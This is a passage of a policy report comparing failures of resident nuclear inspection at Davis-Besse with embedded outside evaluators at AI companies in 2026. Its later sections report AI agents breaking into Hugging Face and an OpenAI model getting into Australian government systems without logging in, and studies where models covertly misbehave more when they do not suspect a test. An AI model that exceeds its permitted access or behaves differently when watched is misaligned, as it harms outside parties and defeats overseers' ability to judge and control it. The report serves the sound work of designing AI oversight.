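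This rule makes sense, because a plant could hardly operate if every dent in a metal covering cast doubt on a safety system. But it explains only why an inspector could not compel the company to act. He could still have asked whether anyone had looked underneath, just as the inspector at Davis-Besse asked about a leaking valve in 1998.

Before the leak, the resident inspectors also had no access to reports of similar failures, which were in a private database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The NRC's staff considered the earlier events too minor to circulate more widely. People at Davis-Besse had also dismissed individual items as unimportant, though in 2020 there were fewer items to connect.

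The staff concluded that the inspectors had followed their procedures and could not reasonably have found the corrosion before the leak. They still recommended training on corrosion under insulation, clearer guidance on how much of a system an inspector must physically examine, and a refresher on the inspection manual. The corrosion training would help inspectors with another wet pipe, but Bell's 2004 objection to the boric acid corrosion training could also be made here.

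The leak shows that, 18 years after Davis-Besse, inspectors could follow the rules and pass visible damage several times without being required to find out what was beneath it. Because it was a single minor leak during a pandemic, it cannot prove that the reforms failed.

### Resident inspection after the 2026 cuts

The NRC still plans to station at least two resident inspectors at every site with an operating power reactor of the present type. It has not decided whether new designs will need any. The main change is in the amount and type of inspection.

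In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and reduce unnecessary burdens. From 1 July 2025, inspectors worked to the minimum number of samples in each procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

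The NRC's executive director, King (2026), later proposed the larger changes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Together with the earlier steps, they would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The existing programme required 2,012 hours a year at a site with two pressurized water reactors, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250. Security inspections, which account for part of the reduction, would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

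The commissioners approved the main proposal on 25 March 2026, with changes recorded in a memorandum by the agency's acting secretary (Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*).

| Part of the programme | Change |
|---|---|
| Resident inspectors' routine procedures | Five eliminated, with their most important parts moved elsewhere; a net loss of 232 hours |
| Inspection during refueling outages | No change to requirements |
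| Review of boric acid corrosion control | Fewer hours |
| Team inspection of how companies correct problems | Every three years instead of two, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope |
| Engineering inspection | 175 hours every three years, in place of a programme averaging 280 hours a year |

Residents will use some of the time they gain to help with engineering, security and emergency planning inspections, which regional specialists used to do. They will also cover for absent colleagues and help when a plant needs extra inspection. King expects the changes to affect regional office staffing, making this help essential. The commissioners ordered new training for the residents' wider role. Residents may therefore see more of the plant, but they will have fewer specialists to consult when they find something they do not understand.

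Supporters of the cuts say plants have become safer. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the cuts "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's performance, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). King reports that the yearly number of events that could lead to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Unplanned reactor shutdowns occur at roughly half their earlier rate, and the average yearly number of findings above the lowest category has been about 70 percent lower since 2015.

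The fall in findings is substantial evidence of better operation, though part of it came from changes to the security thresholds. It is weaker evidence about hidden damage, because a corroding part does not enter the figures until someone finds it or it fails. Davis-Besse had good ratings while its reactor head was corroding, and the NRC inspected it less because of them.

The agency's data on problem-solving inspections support part of the change. Over the latest ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how companies correct problems, more than under any other. Only 12 ranked above the lowest category, and the visiting teams found none of those. Staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work. This is consistent with Davis-Besse, where the visiting team of 2001 passed over the condition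 report on the head. If residents find the significant problems, however, their time for unplanned questions is worth protecting.

The proposal drew at least one formal objection inside the NRC, over new criteria for deciding whether an issue is more than minor. The agency has not published the objection. King wrote that the criteria affect only how the NRC documents findings of very low significance, and that companies must still correct the problems. But after April 2000, the leak at Davis-Besse no longer appeared in inspection reports because it did not count as more than minor. Whether the new criteria make such omissions more likely depends on how inspectors apply them.

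The commissioners asked for an assessment of the combined effects within two years of the final rules under the executive order. They also allowed staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. That safeguard will work only if the remaining inspections can detect the decline, an ability GAO thought the NRC lacked in 2004.

### Which change would have exposed the cavity

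If the rule requiring a bare-metal inspection of the head had been in force in April 2000, the inspection would most probably have exposed the cavity. Workers would have had to clear the acid from around the central nozzles and examine the steel, whatever they believed about the leak.

The more general reforms would have left much more to judgement. Both residents had already reviewed the condition report, so a better summary would not have helped them. Training in boric acid corrosion might well have led one of them to question the red-brown deposits, but the company would have blamed the flanges. Action levels for leakage could have forced another search of the building, but that search might not have included the head.

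The bare-metal rule's one serious weakness is that the company would have carried out the inspection itself, and its record of the 2000 cleaning was wrong. The task force therefore also wanted NRC inspectors to review the head area periodically, in person, by remote camera or from the company's tapes. An inspector who watched the video made after the 2000 cleaning would have seen the remaining deposits.

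Non-visual tests would have been harder to get wrong by accident, and would probably have found the crack in nozzle 3. But they might not have revealed the cavity, which was found only during the repair in 2002.

This answer assumes that damage was visible in April 2000. Laboratory tests could narrow the range of possible cavity depths at that date by reproducing the leak under a crust of acid and comparing the results with the shape of the real cavity. If the cavity was then very small or entirely below the surface, the crack tests would have been more useful than looking at the metal.

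Following up unresolved minor issues is probably the most useful reform for catching a different kind of hidden damage. At Davis-Besse it would have kept the unexplained rust under review until the 2000 outage. The NRC could test this by giving the plant's records from 1999 and 2000, with the names and type of component disguised, to inspectors who do not recognise the case. Some would use the old guidance and others the new, and the NRC would compare how many in each group refused to close the rust issue before the reactor restarted.

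## What the case implies for outside inspectors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Davis-Besse is a less encouraging precedent, because its resident inspectors missed the damage even though they had a permanent office, the right to read the company's problem reports and the backing of a federal agency.

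The people designing the AI arrangements have drawn mainly on banking, so the comparisons with Davis-Besse that follow are this report's inferences, not arguments from their proposals. The comparisons can help identify where an arrangement is likely to fail, but not how often it will.

### Who is inside, and on what terms

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent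 external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Outside those categories, Anthropic's employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can then tell the public whether it thinks they were justified.

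OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do.

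| Evaluator | Host | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months testing whether models would covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
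| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

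OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff get access and decides on each request for more. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no evaluator can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. OpenAI answered that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

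In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

These agreements give the evaluators the right to inspect and, within limits, to publish what they find. Neither CNA's account of METR's position at Anthropic nor Transluce's list of its own terms includes the power to halt training or block a release.

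### Examiners, supervisors and auditors

Some people want government officials to do this work. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a company called Unicorn AI under a future federal law. The company has to accept a resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners because its spending and computing power exceed fixed thresholds. The examiners read its internal test results and the records of who escalated what to whom, but they do not run the company or approve its research.

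A second team, from a national laboratory, tests each new model before the company uses it internally and again before release. In the story, these testers get further with hacking tasks than the company's staff had. The model turns out to be above a danger threshold, though the company had placed it just below. The examiner-in-charge sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond. The company stops using the model in the meantime because its published safety framework requires it to. The government could also issue emergency orders, but it does not need to.

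The story is useful because it is specific about who does what. It isn't evidence that the design works, because its author decided how everyone would behave.

Advocates of continuous supervision think the right to information matters more than being based on site. A supervisor in their model can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings, question any employee and decide what to look into next. Where the supervisor works is a practical question, and bank regulators differ on it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners in large banks, while British regulators mostly do not. Nuclear inspectors have to visit the pumps and pipes, but nearly everything an AI supervisor would want to see is on a computer.

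Davis-Besse gives this view some support. The resident inspectors worked on the same site as the vessel head, but they learned about the deposits from a photograph and a written report. A firm right to see the head cleaned would have helped more than being nearby did.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors start from the company's safety claims and try to prove or disprove them. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have poor access or companies ignore their findings. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, adds that outside evaluators should get whatever kind of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to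 publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has those same rights and an employee's access.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the government to require embedded evaluators but not to employ them. He argues that federal agencies lack the expertise and are fighting over who controls AI policy, while the independent evaluators already know the companies and their staff. He also thinks officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Under his proposal, the evaluators would have little authority of their own. If they saw something alarming, they would call someone in government, who would decide what to do.

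### Fears of capture, leaks and cost

Leicht concedes that evaluators who get on well with a company may become reluctant to confront it. He thinks the danger is greatest now, while the companies choose whether to admit anyone. The experts cited by CNA made a similar point about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that no investigation is independent if the company has the final say over much of the investigation's scope.

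Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These safeguards concern money and careers, which were not the main problem at Davis-Besse. The resident inspectors there reported plenty of bad news, but they accepted a weak explanation from engineers whom the whole agency regarded as competent. An evaluator with no financial ties could make the same mistake.

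AI companies worry about leaks. According to CNA, a person familiar with past dealings said that the information companies guard most closely can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Redacting published reports is a reasonable way to address the worry about leaks. Withholding the information from evaluators does much more harm, because nobody outside the company can then tell what is missing.

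Others doubt that the teams are big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. By comparison, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014.

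A larger programme would still cost little by the standards of nuclear regulation. Unicorn AI is the twelfth company to come under the fictional law, so teams of 10 to 12 at all twelve would need 120 to 144 examiners, plus the laboratory's testers. But Davis-Besse is a reason to be careful about assuming that more inspectors would mean better inspection, because both resident posts were filled in April 2000 and the residents had the crucial report.

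### Six mechanisms and their AI equivalents

The table lists each weakness in the oversight of Davis-Besse, its nearest equivalent at an AI company, and the proposal that comes closest to dealing with it.

| At Davis-Besse | At an AI company | Closest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors relied on the company's own problem reports | Evaluators rely on the company's own tests and alerts | METR's sampling of raw training records; separate government testers |
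| A one-line summary hid the important report | AI agents summarise records that people have no time to read | None; larger teams would help a little |
| A leakage indicator stayed green while the leak rate more than doubled | Models stay just below each danger threshold | Quarterly figures, with the examiners' own estimates |
| A good reputation reduced inspection | Companies that volunteer for scrutiny gain trust | Thresholds based on spending and computing power |
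| Nobody had to pass weak signs upward | Evaluators notice oddities too small to count as findings | Apollo Research's list of questions it could not assess |
| Residents could not stop the reactor, and headquarters chose not to | Evaluators can publish but cannot stop a training run | Safety frameworks that the government can enforce |

#### The company's own reports

A company's tests and alerts show only what its staff thought to look for. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will be able to look beyond them by sampling transcripts from the training run and saved versions of the model, as well as the records of OpenAI's monitors. It will also be able to set its own priorities within the agreed limits. One stated aim is to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. At Davis-Besse, the equivalent would have been the right to watch the inspection tapes, including the one that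 showed acid still on the head after cleaning.

Inspectors can learn as much from employees as from records. At Davis-Besse, an engineer named Prasoon Goyal knew the most about the poor inspections, but his managers would have had little reason to put him forward. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI said that evaluators can also ask to talk to staff who are not on the list. In both cases the employee's managers could find out, which may discourage someone like Goyal. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, which would address this problem directly.

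Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and if the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that refusal. But the rule makes documents much more important than conversations, and people often haven't written down the doubts that matter early on.

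OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, evaluators lose some of their insight into a company when the people who explain it to them leave.

#### Screening by summary

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has shown how hard it is for outside inspectors to get through all the reading. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site over three visits. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

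In 2001 an NRC team passed over the report on the Davis-Besse head because its summary left out the colour and the amount of the acid. An AI agent could omit such a detail just as easily, and no one reading its summary would know. Unlike a list of titles, however, AI agents can go through the full records again whenever someone thinks of a better question. It would be sensible for people to read a random sample of complete transcripts and compare them with the agents' summaries, so that they at least know how much the summaries tend to leave out.

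#### Thresholds and slow trends

AI companies promise in their safety frameworks to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Each new version can come a little closer to that level without triggering any action. The NRC's leakage indicator had the same defect because it compared the plant's leak rate with a fixed limit instead of its normal rate.

Unicorn AI has to report each quarter how much of its computing power goes to autonomous research work and how many of the results a person reviews. The examiners make independent estimates, and a large difference from the company's figures is a warning. This is the best answer to the threshold problem in any of the proposals, since a series of figures can show a gradual change. But someone has to look at the series, because a steady drift could continue for years if the regulator acts only on changes that the company must report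 as "material".

In the story, the examiner-in-charge also notices a change that no indicator would cover. A test that used to take six weeks now takes two, and she asks why. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse noticed something similar in the clogged air filters, but the company looked for the cause and did not find it. The examiner's question is useful only if she can insist on an answer.

#### The good performer

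Anthropic deserves credit for opening itself to evaluators more than OpenAI has. But its openness is evidence about its management, not about whether a particular model is safe. Confusing the two would be similar to the mistake the NRC made when it reduced its inspection of Davis-Besse because the plant had good ratings.

Under the fictional law, a good record does not exempt a company from inspection, because the requirement depends on the company's size. The laboratory's specialists also test for the same danger at every company, so they can compare a trusted developer with the rest. A regulator with limited staff will still want to send more inspectors to companies with known problems, which is reasonable up to a point. It could reserve a fixed share of its inspections for randomly chosen topics, regardless of a company's record.

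#### Weak signs

Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and will give the committee its complete findings. The residents' reports at Davis-Besse went no further than a regional manager, so a direct line to people above the managers is an improvement. But this line is designed for findings and disputes, and an evaluator who has only seen something slightly odd has neither.

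In its two published reports, Apollo Research will list the questions it could not assess. The unexplained rust at Davis-Besse would have belonged on such a list, but requiring somebody to explain it before the reactor restarted would have made the difference. An AI equivalent, which none of the proposals includes, might be a register of unexplained behaviour that the company would have to explain before it began its next large training run.

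OpenAI has also split the work among four organisations. METR will study one training run, Transluce the company's tests, Apollo Research the risk of covert sabotage and Goodfire the inner workings of the models. Each may see a fact that seems minor by itself. Unless they can share their findings with each other, they could repeat the NRC's failure to combine what different members of its staff knew.

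#### Stopping work

A resident inspector could not shut down the reactor, but the NRC could have. In November 2001 it had drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a later shutdown date. The power to stop work is therefore not enough. It also matters whether work continues while the evidence is inconclusive, as it did at Davis-Besse in 2001.

The fictional law deals with this only in part. If the testers find that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must stop using it internally. If they find nothing within 30 days, the company may go ahead. The testers can get more time only by requesting it in writing with a reason. The argument for the deadline is that a review with no time limit is an indefinite hold, which would be unfair to the company. That is true, but a deadline that favours the company also rewards slow cooperation and difficult questions. A better rule might distinguish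 between a test that found no danger and one that the testers could not finish.

METR's right to publish gives it a different kind of influence at Anthropic. A damaging report could embarrass the company or persuade an official to intervene. In the Unicorn story, the findings stay confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a regulator had been too lenient. Critics were able to reconstruct the NRC's negotiations over Davis-Besse from its internal papers, but only after workers had found the cavity.

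### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and the company's own account, the model found a way, without needing to log in, to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page.

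| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and the company begins to review earlier activity |
| Mid-August | The review turns up the Australian access |
| 10 September | OpenAI sends a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads it |
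| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, and reports that OpenAI had logged it by 12 August. Going by those dates, OpenAI was unaware of the access for the first 55 of the 84 days before the email and knew about it for the other 29. An embedded evaluator would have had a different task in each period.

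No embedded evaluator was at OpenAI in June, but the records must have existed by then, because OpenAI later found the access by going back through them. An evaluator free to choose what to investigate could have searched them for contact with government websites within days. However, until July there was little reason to choose that search over hundreds of others. The attack on Hugging Face then gave investigators a reason to check whether the agents had done something similar before. OpenAI checked this itself and took until August to find the Australian case. An evaluator might have found it a few weeks earlier, or might have been slower, with only a handful of people to search the same mass of records.

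The scope of an evaluator's access could have ruled out even that. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it would miss an incident in any other run. Transluce will receive a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, which gives it a better chance of finding such an incident, but its task is to judge OpenAI's evaluations and it will stay for six weeks. An evaluator would have needed a standing right to search all the logs to look for the incident wherever and whenever it occurred.

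The task was much easier from mid-August because OpenAI's staff knew about the access. An evaluator needed only to hear of it and ask who had told the Australians. METR's team at Anthropic would have a good chance of hearing about a similar incident, because it has access to internal systems and employees can speak to it freely. An evaluator under OpenAI's present terms would be less likely to hear of one, because it has no access to Slack and is limited to a list of approved contacts.

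The evaluator's options after that are less clear. He could have pressed OpenAI to send a warning and, under Transluce's terms, might have raised the matter with the board's committee. A published report would probably have come too late to help. The agreements, as Transluce and CNA describe them, do not give evaluators a right to warn an incident's victim directly. Federal examiners like those in the Unicorn story could have told their own government, which could have told Australia's.

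According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full report, but conceded that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. It is natural to wait for a full explanation, and to some extent people did so at Davis-Besse, where the source of the rust remained an open question for years and nobody treated it as urgent. A rule requiring companies to warn those affected within a fixed time would have done more about the 29 days than an evaluator would have. The evaluator's job would then have been to check that the company followed the rule.

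The Australian side lost time too. The email reached the right agency, but no one there asked OpenAI a question for 12 days. A warning has to reach someone who recognises it as one. At Davis-Besse, the branch chief heard about the leak from his inspectors for more than two years without acting on it.

The Australian access may also have been part of a pattern. In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, and the incidents may vary widely in seriousness. But if there were close to 80, an evaluator could have learned more from the full list than from any single incident, just as someone at the NRC could have learned more by considering the leak, the rust and the acid together.

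### Where the comparison breaks down

It is harder for an AI evaluator to object to anything than it was for the inspectors at Davis-Besse, because they could point to legal limits on leakage and the evaluator has mostly the company's own promises. But the legal limit also had a drawback at Davis-Besse, where people took a leak below 1 gallon per minute as a sign that all was well.

Nuclear engineers also had decades of operating records and a common measure of danger, core damage frequency. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for the chance that a model will act against its developers. An evaluator can report that a model did something strange but may be unable to say whether that model is twice as dangerous as the last one. The nuclear figures were less reliable than they looked, since the 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse left out the corrosion. Even so, the NRC's staff could argue about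 a number and find its weak points.

The cavity grew over at least four years, so the company and the NRC had more than one refueling outage in which to find it. An AI company can train and start using a new model in far less time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding largely on these grounds. Outside evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, when nobody from outside was looking. A team that visits for six weeks could also miss such an episode if it happened before or after the visit.

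Some AI models also change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test, whereas steel corrodes the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A model could therefore pass an inspection partly because it recognised that it was being inspected.

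Reading a model's written reasoning does not always reveal awareness of being tested. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed such awareness at a rate of 0.8 percent, while measurements of the model's internal activity found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators need access to the internal activity as well. Nuclear inspection offers less guidance on this problem than on any other part of the AI proposals.

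The biggest advantage evaluators have over nuclear inspectors is that they can go back and examine old evidence. Nobody can now establish how deep the cavity was in April 2000, because no one looked at the bare steel then and the evidence is gone. An AI company can keep its logs and old versions of its models, and an evaluator can search them months later for something no one had thought of at the time. This works only if the company recorded the right things, kept them and lets the evaluator search widely.

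Embedded evaluation is easier to test than resident inspection was. OpenAI could give a team of evaluators its logs from June 2026, with the names of the Australian systems disguised, and ask them to report anything that needed explaining. The evaluators would have to be people who did not recognise the case. If they missed the access to those systems even with all the records, working on site would not have helped. If they found it, OpenAI could repeat the exercise under the narrower terms of its current pilots to see how much the restrictions hinder detection.
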